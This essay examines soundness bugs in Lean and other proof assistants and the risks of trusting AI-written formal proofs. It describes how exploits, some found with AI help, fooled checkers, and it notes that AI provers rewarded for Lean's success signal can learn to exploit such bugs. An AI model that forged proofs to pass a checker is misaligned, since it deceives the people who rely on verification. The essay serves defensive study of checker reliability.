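On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of a conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a slightly old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker, accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug. The same trick could also have been used to "prove" the conjecture.

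Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the bug report and released a corrected version the same day. The release note *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) warned that the bug could also be exploited against comparator.

The bug was in the way the kernel handles certain definitions of data types. Here is a harmless example:

```lean
inductive Labeled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Labeled α n

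inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labeled Tree 7 → Tree
```

A `Labeled` object contains one object of type α. Its type also includes a number n, but n appears nowhere in the contents. A tree is either a leaf or a node that contains a labeled tree, so the definition of `Tree` uses `Tree` inside `Labeled`. To handle this, the kernel builds an auxiliary type with the contents of `Labeled Tree 7` written out directly, which drops the 7 because it isn't part of the contents.

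Before the fix, the kernel did not check what was in the position of the 7, so an attacker could put a meaningless expression there. In Lean, a proof is an expression whose type is the statement it proves, so an expression with the wrong type can be used to forge a proof once it is inside the system.

Nanoda did check that position, but it had a different bug. Some expressions extract one component of a larger object, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and include the name of the object's type. Nanoda didn't verify that name. De Moura explains that the disproof was constructed so that the old nanoda would accept the expression that Lean never inspected.

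Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that the two discoveries came so close together because models strong enough to find the Lean bug had recently become available.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed a separate bug in each program, but that users have to keep both programs up to date. The fix to nanoda was several days old when Kumar published, so the latest version would have rejected the disproof.

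A second checker is a good defense against accidental errors, because two programs with unrelated bugs will almost never both fail on the same proof written in good faith. People therefore multiply the two failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail. This makes the checkers look much safer than they are when someone can choose a proof to suit them. Kumar's file got past both checkers because a single expression exploited a bug in each.

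### The other bugs of 2026

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean had released a fix for another soundness bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways.

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs, using an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The results appear in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), of 10 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), of 21 August. Leaving out problems that the developers consider harmless or only possibly harmful, Lean fixed nine faults in a month that could have let a false proof through:

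| Release | Fault | What stops a false proof that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Some definitions could contain variables that stood for nothing | Comparator |
| 28 July | The kernel left an argument unchecked (the Collatz bug) | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | The kernel didn't recognize some ways of writing `Prop`, the type of all statements | Nanoda |
| 10 August | The module system, which controls what one file can use from another, had a fault | Comparator or nanoda |
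| 10 August | A name chosen by a user could clash with one the kernel generates | Comparator or nanoda |
| 21 August | The result of an equality test could depend on earlier tests | Nanoda |
| 21 August | The kernel could misjudge whether something was a statement | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | A counter in the memory system could overflow | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Old versions of GMP could miscalculate in rare cases | Any kernel that doesn't use GMP |

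The equality bug shows how subtle these faults can be. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored the results of successful tests and combined them. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it would then accept that A equals C, even if a direct test of A against C would have failed.

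The kernel was still correct whenever it found two expressions equal. But it also uses equality tests to generate the rules for reasoning by induction about each data type. An attacker could order the tests so that the same one failed at one point and passed at another, making two parts of the same rule disagree. An OpenAI agent found two ways to turn this into a proof of `False`. The fix was to make the kernel store only the exact pairs it had already tested.

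The memory bug was in how Lean counts references to each object, not in its logic. Lean reuses an object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could create enough references to overflow it. Lean would then reuse memory that the kernel still needed, and the attacker could exploit the corrupted data to get a proof of `False`.

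Lean's releases for Linux had also included a version of GMP with known bugs. Since 21 August Lean has required a newer version, and by default the kernel now rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes, or roughly 300 million digits. This keeps its calculations in a range where GMP is well tested.

Rocq, a proof assistant with a similar kind of logic to Lean's, was also affected. In March 2026, a search with Claude found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq.

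### Two short proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

In January 2026 James Hanson posted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. The proof, in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson 2026), made Lean treat the negative number −4,294,967,296 as a natural number without converting it. Lean's kernel accepted the result, called `badNat`, as an ordinary number. Lean could then prove both that `badNat` was not less than or equal to 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 and that it was not greater. Every natural number is one or the other, so this is a contradiction, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction. The proof also passed SafeVerify, a tool for screening submitted Lean proofs.

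The security firm Trail of Bits published the second short proof in September. While using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review method, the firm found the bug in a function that extracts part of a string of text. If you ask for one byte at a position extremely far past the end of the string, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

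The proof evaluates the same text extraction in two ways. Ordinary evaluation gives an empty string, while `native_decide` runs the compiled version and gives "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a nonempty one, which is a contradiction. Lean's editor still showed its usual blue check marks beside the theorem.

The kernel worked correctly. `native_decide` is designed to make it accept the compiled program's answer as an axiom, and here that answer was wrong. When Trail of Bits ran Lean's command for listing the axioms behind the theorem, a fourth axiom appeared after the three standard ones, with `native_decide` in its name. Anyone who ran that command would have known that the proof depended on the compiler. This trick could not have worked in Anthropic's formal proof, which uses only the standard axioms.

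Lean's developers proposed a fix for the unsafe memory access about 90 minutes after the report and adopted it within about three hours. They took five days to make the two versions of the function agree.

The Lean Language Reference explains that this kind of mismatch is a general risk. A programmer can attach a fast compiled version to any function in a library without proving that the two versions agree. Anyone who uses native evaluation has to trust each of these replacements. Comparator and other external checkers can't check proofs that use native evaluation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

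### Smaller kernels or more of them

Isabelle's record is much better, with about one soundness error a decade. Paulson writes that it has had more bugs than HOL Light or HOL4, two related systems, but far fewer than certain others. He thinks the main reason for these differences is how much each system's kernel has to do.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining data types and generating their induction principles. The Collatz bug, the name clash and the equality exploits all involved those rules. According to Paulson, several soundness bugs in Rocq came from similar features involving recursive functions and pattern matching. Isabelle's usual logic has only a few basic principles, and everything else has to be built from them outside the kernel.

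For instance, suppose a user wants to define the even numbers by saying that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. A kernel could have a special rule for definitions like this. Isabelle instead defines the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2, and then has to prove that this set behaves as the user wanted. If the programmers got this construction wrong, the proof would fail and the user would see an error, whereas a mistake in a built-in kernel rule could lead to a contradiction. Isabelle can also do arithmetic this way, with binary numbers defined from the basic principles.

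Paulson admits that building everything this way is extremely tedious for the people who write the software, and compares it to breaking rocks. But the bugs of July and August support his diagnosis. Lean's developers seem to agree with part of it, since de Moura reports that Arthur Adjedj is renovating the kernel and working on simpler kernels.

Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs. Isabelle follows an approach that goes back to Robin Milner, in which only the rules of the kernel, a protected part of the program, can create a theorem. Isabelle therefore has no need to keep the proof afterwards. Lean does keep it, partly so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson considers this a cumbersome backup that may not work when it is needed.

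He wrote this on 30 July, when he knew of no independent checker that had caught a false proof after a kernel accepted it. The evidence has since shifted against him. Nanoda caught all the mistakes that OpenAI's cybersecurity model found before 1 August, and it rejected both of the equality exploits. People already knew that each proof was false, so nanoda didn't stop anyone from being misled. But it rejected false proofs that Lean's kernel had accepted, and it could do so only because Lean stores proofs.

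How much a second checker adds depends partly on whether it was derived from the first, but its origin is only a rough guide to which mistakes it will catch. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because it derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It shared the Collatz bug, but the developers think it did not have the August fault in recognizing statements. Nanoda, which is a separate program, accepted a false proof based on that fault.

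The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many checkers on the same tests. Its *Round in progress* describes tests ranging from small exercises on single features of the logic to tests that a correct checker has to reject, and includes a request for more of the latter. That request seems right, because a kernel that accepted everything would pass any test made only of valid proofs. The developers have now added the Collatz exploit to the collection.

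Another defense is to prove that a kernel works. Carneiro is doing this for lean4lean, but in August his proof did not yet cover data types, the part that contained the Collatz bug. De Moura says that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. The kernel con-leche already has a proof of consistency, but faults in Lean's compiler and runtime system remain a risk. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so it would be hard for a false proof to pass both kernels.

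This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A fault in that kernel could in principle have let through a false proof that con-leche is consistent. But this could only have happened if the proof happened to use the fault, and other kernels can check the same proof.

Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 for readers who care about soundness above all, and calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice. Candle is part of the CakeML project, which has a verified compiler, so it also covers the compilation step that con-leche leaves unverified. But a mathematician who wants to formalize modern number theory will probably choose Lean for its library, Mathlib, however good Candle's kernel is.

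Since version 4.35.0, Lean users can recheck a project with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron using a single command, which also runs the official kernel in a form that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. Readers who see a claim that "comparator accepted the proof" still need to check which kernels it ran, because nanoda is switched off in the sample settings in the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, though the online version of comparator now uses it by default.

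### Accidents and deliberate searches

These bugs worry people who check AI-written proofs much more than they worry people who write proofs by hand, and both groups have good reasons.

Someone writing an ordinary proof would almost never trigger one of the kernel bugs. In the Collatz case, the part of Lean that reads a user's code would have rejected the meaningless expression, so a program had to construct the expression and send it straight to the kernel to exploit the bug. De Moura says the same about the other mistakes that OpenAI's model had found by 1 August. The Lean Language Reference still describes the blue check marks as sufficient for everyday work.

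A program that searches for anything the checker will accept is much more likely to trigger a flaw than a person writing proofs, because it makes far more attempts. Suppose one in 10 million attempted proofs would trigger a certain flaw. An author who writes 10,000 proofs has about a 0.1 percent chance of ever triggering it, while a system that makes 50 million attempts has a better than 99 percent chance. An AI's chance may be higher still, because it can read the kernel's source code instead of guessing at random.

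The risk also depends on whether the statement is true. An honest author usually works on a theorem that experts already believe, so even if a proof triggered a bug, the theorem would probably still be true. But if someone asks an AI to prove a false statement, a sound kernel will reject every attempt, so any accepted proof must exploit a fault. The more false conjectures people give the AI, and the longer they let it run, the more likely it is that an accepted proof is bogus.

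The system doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen, because developers often train AI provers by rewarding them when Lean reports success. If Lean wrongly reports success, as it did with `apply?`, training rewards exploiting the bug just as it rewards a valid proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore recommends using the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final test.

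One suggestion after the Collatz case was to restrict which programs can send expressions directly to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could still write Lean's stored proof files directly or tamper with the computer's memory, so the kernel has to detect bad expressions wherever they come from. This seems right to me, and it also means that a kernel's good record with honest users doesn't establish how well it will withstand an attacker. Isabelle's rate of one error a decade comes mostly from years in which people were trying to write valid proofs, so we can't infer from it how many faults a determined AI search would find.

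Writing on Xena, Buzzard rejects both the idea that a paper with Lean code must be correct and the idea that soundness bugs make the code nearly worthless. How much kernel bugs matter in practice depends on who wrote the proof. A kernel is extremely reliable on a proof that a person wrote in good faith. If an AI wrote the proof and nobody has read it, a reader should want the list of axioms and the agreement of several current kernels before trusting it as much.

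### Whether a bug has ever cost mathematicians a theorem

Mathematicians seem never to have had to give up an accepted theorem because of a soundness bug. Hanson and Trail of Bits wrote their false proofs of Fermat's theorem to demonstrate faults, and the theorem was already known to be true. The Collatz disproof lasted three days. By comparison, Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem stayed in the refereed literature for more than 20 years before Voevodsky accepted that it was wrong.

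The comparison favors formal proof, but there are far fewer formal theorems than refereed ones, and people have mostly formalized results they already had good reason to believe. A bug that affected the proof of a true theorem might also go unnoticed, or somebody might repair the proof after an update and not think it worth reporting.

The evidence for Lean is more direct. If one of Mathlib's theorems depended on a kernel bug, a kernel without that bug should reject its proof. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists at least a dozen checkers that accept the whole library. Some are closely related, such as the official kernel and its nightly version, but the list also includes nanoda and con-leche. Con-leche's consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking procedure itself.

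The largest AI-written proofs, which people are least able to read, are also the hardest for now to recheck with several kernels. De Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects the size of Anthropic's 13-million-line project, and one newer Lean proof already has more than 50 million lines.

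## Whether the checked statement is the theorem people mean

Rechecking a proof with more kernels makes it more certain that the statement in the formal file follows from the axioms. But a kernel checks only that file, not the paper announcing the result, so people have to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem mathematicians mean.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

In a November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gave an example of how easily a formal statement can go wrong. It is essentially this:

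```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then a^n + b^n equals c^n. Lean still compiles the code, because the code only defines the statement and doesn't prove it. Lean would reject any attempt at a proof.

Adding the conditions 0 < a and 0 < b repairs the statement. The condition 0 < c is unnecessary because a sum of two positive numbers can't equal 0^n.

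Someone would probably notice a mistake like this, since anyone who tried to prove the statement would get stuck and eventually ask why. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous.

### A trivial version of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture can go wrong in that more dangerous way. Here is the correct formal statement again, this time as a definition, followed by a plausible mis-statement:

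```lean
import Mathlib

def rad (n : ℕ) : ℕ := ∏ p ∈ n.primeFactors, p

def ABC : Prop :=
  ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε → ∃ K : ℝ, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
    0 < a → 0 < b → Nat.Coprime a b → a + b = c →
      (c : ℝ) < K * (rad (a * b * c) : ℝ) ^ (1 + ε)

def EasyABC : Prop :=
  ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
    0 < a → 0 < b → Nat.Coprime a b → a + b = c →
      ∃ K : ℝ, (c : ℝ) < K * (rad (a * b * c) : ℝ) ^ (1 + ε)
```

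The two differ only in the position of `∃ K`, "there is a K". In `ABC`, one K has to work for every triple, while in `EasyABC` each triple can have its own K. For 1 + 8 = 9 we can take K = 10, and in general K = c + 1 works because the radical is never less than 1. So `EasyABC` can be proved in a few lines, using nothing interesting about primes. Every kernel would accept the proof, and its list of axioms would look normal.

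Leaving out the hypothesis `Nat.Coprime a b` would make the formal statement of the abc conjecture false, because the triples 2^k + 2^k = 2^(k+1) all have radical 2 while c grows without limit.

Two correct statements of the same conjecture can also look different. nLab's *abc conjecture* states that only finitely many triples have quality at least 1 + ε. Google DeepMind's *abc conjecture*, part of a collection of formal statements of open problems, gives three versions in Lean, one of which uses "greater than" instead of "at least". The difference doesn't matter, because the claim covers every ε, and a triple with quality at least 1 + ε also has quality greater than 1 + ε/2.

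The DeepMind file expresses the condition that a, b and c have no common factors by putting them in a set and requiring different members of the set to be coprime. Since a set ignores repetition, Lean doesn't compare a with b when they are equal. It still compares a with c, which is then 2a, and those are coprime only if a is 1, so the triples 2^k + 2^k = 2^(k+1) with k ≥ 1 are excluded. The statement is therefore correct, but a reader has to work through this case to confirm it.

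Misstatements are common in the collections of problems that developers use to test AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problem statements. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and certified 398 of them mechanically, for instance by finding a counterexample. These figures don't give an error rate, because the 10,000 statements include problems from several versions of the same collections.

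Many of the warnings concerned Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For natural numbers, Lean sets both 2 − 3 and 2/0 equal to 0. One problem was misstated because it required a sequence to have no period shorter than N. In Lean, 0 counts as a shorter period, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. No sequence therefore met the condition, so any conclusion about such a sequence could be proved.

### Why both theorems are easy cases

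Someone who knows a little Lean can check the statement of either theorem in a few minutes. Mathlib defines the basic concepts in both statements, and thousands of other theorems use these definitions. A reader who is unsure about `rad` can check in Lean that `rad 72` is 6.

The harder definitions inside a proof can't change what either theorem means, even if one of them is badly wrong. Suppose Anthropic's agents had defined "modular" so loosely that every elliptic curve was modular. Wiles's part of the argument would have become trivial. But Ribet's part has to show that Frey's curve is not modular, and under the loose definition this could only be true if Frey's curve didn't exist. To finish that step, the agents would have had to prove Fermat's Last Theorem some other way.

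### Statements that take thousands of lines

Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is five lines long, but those lines rely on definitions in other files. By Buzzard's count, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions the statement uses.

The statement needs so many definitions because the theorem lists many kinds of groups, and each has to be defined. According to Axiom, the list contains the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen further infinite families, and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements, and Robert Griess constructed it using an algebra of dimension 196,884. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully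 checked Axiom's definitions of them.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound system could not prove it.

This argument works well for missing groups but not for extra ones. If the list included a group that isn't simple, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true. If one family were defined so broadly that it contained every finite group, the claim would be as trivial as `EasyABC`. So someone still has to read the definitions or prove further facts about them.

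Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, does the second of these for a separate set of definitions. He constructs eight infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, not including the Monster, then proves how many elements they have and that they are simple, apart from stated exceptions. The smallest sporadic group, for instance, should have 7,920 elements, and a mistake in its construction would probably give a different number. If someone proved that Axiom's definitions give the same groups as Höhn's, both sets of definitions would be more credible.

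The Hodge conjecture is harder still to state. It roughly predicts which topological features of shapes defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. A formal statement proposed for DeepMind's collection relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Mathlib doesn't yet define, for example, the cycle class map, which connects the smaller shapes with the topological features. Buzzard could cite Axiom's proof as evidence that its statement of the classification was right, but that kind of evidence isn't available for a conjecture that hasn't been proved.

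Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the guide to DeepMind's collection, warns that formal statements without proofs can contain subtle inaccuracies. Its maintainers rely on careful human review and encourage contributors to add short test theorems about new definitions. They also planned to run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving AI, on the statements from time to time. If AlphaProof proved a famous open conjecture in a few lines, that would be a reason to recheck the formal statement.

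### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers at once. By Buzzard's count, 290 of them came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those (13 percent) the code doesn't state the main theorem. A reader who assumed that Lean had verified the main theorem would have been wrong about those papers even if Lean had no bugs.

One of the 38 is a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question from 1960 about a number that measures how badly behaved a singular point is. The headline theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which isn't Lech's conjecture, though Buzzard calls it an impressive achievement in its own right. He adds that OpenAI never claimed the code proved the main theorems, and he has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

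Anyone who opens that file and the paper together can see the mismatch, but other mismatches are harder to spot. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that many of the papers and their formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". They also found most of the papers impenetrable, which makes the comparison harder because a reader has to understand both versions of a theorem to tell whether they match.

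OpenAI's release also contains evidence in favor of formal checking. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean would have rejected a faithful formalization of the step with the wrong sign. The 38 mismatches are still a reason to read Lean code before relying on it.

### Buzzard's four tests

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

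1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard had to borrow a machine to compile the code for the Fermat proof. The third question is whether the code contains `sorry`, extra axioms, or imported files that change what the statement means. People can address the fourth by checking the proof with other kernels. Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's code would fail the remaining tests, but for many of the papers, nobody had answered all four questions.

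Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's answers to the same questions about 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on the axiom of choice, although the site had said they didn't. It is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the theorems were still valid. The dependence arose because a change in Lean's library had led Lean to use a different proof of a routine fact.

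The review found more problems on the first question. Thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and the review listed about twenty further discrepancies to deal with later. In most of those, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page discussed what that definition was supposed to represent. AI agents carried out this small review on their own site, so it can't show how common such mismatches are elsewhere. But it shows that every kernel can accept a proof that people then describe incorrectly.

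### Auditing a formal proof

Mark Adams argued for checks like these in 2016, when people wrote formal proofs largely by hand. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, proposed that an independent expert should examine each major formal proof without relying on its authors' reputation. The auditor would consider several possible failures:

- The files might not build, or might build without producing the theorem.
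- The final statement, or a definition behind it, might be wrong.
- Added axioms might contradict each other.
- The proof assistant might have a soundness bug.
- The proof assistant might display the theorem misleadingly.

Adams carried out part of such an audit on Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The main part of Flyspeck ended with a theorem in HOL Light that the Kepler conjecture is true if a certain classification of graphs is complete and certain inequalities hold. The project proved the two assumptions elsewhere. A program in Isabelle produced the list of graphs. HOL Light proved about 23,000 inequalities in roughly 600 separate sessions, which took about 5,000 hours of computing in total. Another routine then checked that the sessions had proved the right inequalities from compatible definitions, and allowed the main session to assume them.

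No single run of one kernel checked the whole proof, so an auditor has to confirm that the pieces fit together, for example that "graph" means the same thing in Isabelle as in HOL Light. The kernels can't check this match between statements inside the proof, just as they can't check that the formal statement matches the published theorem.

Misleading display is a problem because people read what is on the screen, while the kernel checks an expression stored in memory. Freek Wiedijk called a proof assistant Pollack-inconsistent if it can print a theorem in a form that means something false when someone types it back in. He named the idea after the computer scientist Randy Pollack and gave examples from several major systems. Here is a simple trick of this kind in Lean:

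```lean
local notation "False" => True

theorem paradox : False := trivial
```

The first line makes Lean parse the text `False` as `True`. The second line then looks like a proof of a contradiction, but the kernel receives only a proof of `True` and correctly accepts it. The proof also uses no unusual axioms. A reader would easily notice the trick in a two-line file, but probably not in a library of 250,000 lines.

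### What comparator leaves to people

Changing the notation doesn't work against Comparator, which compares the underlying expressions of the submitted theorem and the trusted statement, including every definition that the statement uses, instead of their text.

But comparator can't check whether the file containing the trusted statement is correct. It would correctly accept a proof of a few lines if that file contained `EasyABC` by mistake, and it would reject every correct proof of the real theorem if the file contained Buzzard's false Fermat. The Lean Language Reference lists human error in the trusted file as a risk that remains even after the strictest check. For the classification theorem, the trusted file would have to include or import the thousands of lines of definitions, so somebody would still need to read them.

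The problem gets worse when a question leaves part of the answer open. *Comparator*, the tool's documentation on Reservoir, describes a file that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The submitter has to supply an answer and prove that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. But the submitter can give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. According to the documentation, a person or some other checker therefore always has to look at answers of this kind.

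A short file containing only the statement is also useful when nobody is trying to cheat. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Martin Dvořák posted the few definitions needed to understand what Morph Labs had proved about abc. Anyone who read them could see that the theorem was about the number of exceptions to the conjecture and did not prove the conjecture.

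### Whether referees do any better

Supporters of formal checking can reply that referees misread statements too, such as the misprinted test in the paper on regular primes. A printed theorem can also be ambiguous in ways that a formal one can't, so two readers may accept it but understand it differently.

Reading a formal statement is also far less work than refereeing a proof. Axiom's project produced about 43.1 million lines of code, and the 5,600 lines of definitions make up about one line in 7,700. If experts read those lines carefully once, everyone else can rely on their reading, provided nobody changes the lines afterwards. So the need to check the statement doesn't cancel the advantage of having a kernel check the proof.

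Still, referees have one advantage in that they usually know what the author is trying to say. A number theorist who reads Fermat's Last Theorem in a paper will assume that the numbers are positive even if the author forgot to say so. Readers correct many such misstatements without noticing them, but a kernel checks the proof against the statement as written, so a formal proof may depend on the mistake.

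Mathematicians can also catch a bad statement through its consequences. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a formal version of Problem 124 from the list of questions that Paul Erdős posed. The proof was so easy that it led people to discover that the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended. A definition with absurd consequences should attract attention in the same way, especially if other people try to use it.

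That protection is much weaker when the mistake leaves a theorem that is still hard and plausible. Corollary 5.4 in the paper on Lech's conjecture is a real result, so its difficulty wouldn't make anyone suspicious. An extra group in the classification might cause no trouble until someone needed to know that every group on the list is simple. A new definition that only one project has used has had little chance to lead to an absurd consequence.

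AI can help with the reading, though it isn't clear how much. In a test on 92 problems, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found that GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the known faults in the problems and their formal versions, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. Newer models are probably better. But a model that gets a definition wrong when writing a formal statement may make the same mistake when reviewing one, so it makes sense for a person or a different model to do the review.

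Readers are most likely to catch a misstatement when the theorem is famous. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow distinguished a well-known conjecture from a lemma in a preprint. Many people know what the abc conjecture should say, and they can agree on a formal version before anyone proves it. For the lemma, an average referee working alone has to compare the Lean code with the paper, which Chow considers very hard even when the author is honest and helpful.

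## What two famous cases can show about mathematics in general

Timothy Chow distinguishes between a famous conjecture and a lemma in a preprint, and the distinction applies to proofs as well as to statements. Much of what happened to the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the abc conjecture happened because the statements were famous, so neither proof is typical of proofs in ordinary papers.

### Why the two cases are not a sample

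Referees caught the mistake in Wiles's proof and, if the critics are right, missed the one in Mochizuki's, which makes one miss in two. Even if these two were a random sample of all the faulty proofs ever submitted to journals, a 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 1 percent to 99 percent.

These two cases weren't chosen at random, and it isn't obvious whether they make refereeing look more or less reliable than it usually is. An ordinary referee with a day to spend would probably do worse than Katz, who spent about 350 hours on Wiles's manuscript. But the same referee might do better on a typical paper than Mochizuki's referees did on his, because most papers are far easier to follow.

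Mochizuki's proof is also famous partly because experts disagree about it. Suppose journals accept 100,000 proofs, 3,000 of them are wrong, and one of the wrong ones leads to a public dispute. People who follow the news would hear the same story whether 30 or 30,000 of the proofs were wrong. The dispute shows that a journal can accept a proof that most of the field rejects, but not how often this happens.

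People choose theorems to formalize in a similarly biased way. Hales's examples are the four-color theorem, the odd-order theorem about finite groups, the Kepler conjecture, sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions, and Fermat's Last Theorem. For nearly all of these, experts had accepted a proof before anyone finished a formal one. The formal proof of Fermat's theorem also came after people had spent three decades simplifying the argument.

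The two records also cover different kinds of error, so their totals can't be compared. Lean's developers fixed nine faults in a month, while Axiom reported 34 notable problems in 15,000 pages of group theory. An error in a published paper is already part of a proof that somebody accepted, but perhaps none of the hundreds of thousands of proofs that Lean has checked depends on a given bug.

A fairer measure is the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, and several kernels accept all of them. If none depends on a bug, and if we treat them as independent trials, the failure rate is very likely below 1 in 100,000. But the theorems aren't independent, since one bug could affect thousands of them, and they are mostly standard results that people formalized in good faith.

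### How much a check adds

Here is the same measure for refereeing, with invented rates. Of 1,000 submitted proofs, 900 are correct. Referees pass all of those and catch 70 percent of the 100 wrong ones, so 30 wrong proofs get through. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

900 / (900 + 30) ≈ 96.8 percent.

The true catch rate could easily be lower. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 journal editors and got 13 replies. On average, the editors who replied thought that 52.3 percent of referees do a good job of checking correctness. If those referees caught every wrong proof and the others caught none, about 48 wrong proofs would get through, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct would fall to 95 percent. The drop is small because most proofs are already correct when they are submitted.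 With no refereeing at all, the share would be 90 percent.

Now suppose the proofs are formal and the kernel accepts one wrong proof in 10,000. Of the 100 wrong proofs, it would accept 0.01 on average, so about one accepted proof in 90,000 would be wrong.

But some formal proofs don't prove the theorem their authors announced. If 2 percent of the accepted ones have this problem, only 98 percent establish the announced theorem, which is barely better than refereeing. At 13 percent, the rate that Buzzard found among OpenAI's papers with Lean code, the figure would be 87 percent. (This is a little generous to referees, because it assumes that they never misread a statement.)

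A thousandfold improvement in the kernel would hardly change these figures. Having somebody read the statements would help much more. If readers caught nine in ten of the mismatches, the 2 percent would fall to 0.2 percent, and 99.8 percent of the accepted proofs would establish the announced theorem.

### When two checks fail together

The value of a second check depends on how it does with the proofs that got past the first:

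P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose a second referee, as good as the first, reads the 30 wrong proofs that got through. If the two referees' mistakes are independent, the second passes 30 percent of them, or 9, and the share of correct proofs rises to 99 percent. But an error that one expert missed is one that another is more likely than usual to miss. If both referees trust the author and skip the same routine-looking step, the second might pass 80 percent of the 30, or 24. The share of correct proofs is then 97.4 percent, hardly better than with one referee.

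Many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that this is because experts check proofs in different ways, depending on their background and preferences, so each additional expert makes a substantial error less likely. If that is right, a reader should care more about how much the experts' methods differed than about how many experts checked the proof.

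This also makes agreement between referees hard to interpret. Geist and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A mathematics conference scored 0.78, while four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science averaged 0.13. Mathematicians may judge more objectively, but two referees who overlook the same gap will also agree. The scores measured whether referees wanted to accept a paper, which depends on more than whether it is correct. Löwe later co-wrote a paper concluding that agreement between reviewers can't show whether mathematics is exceptional in this way.

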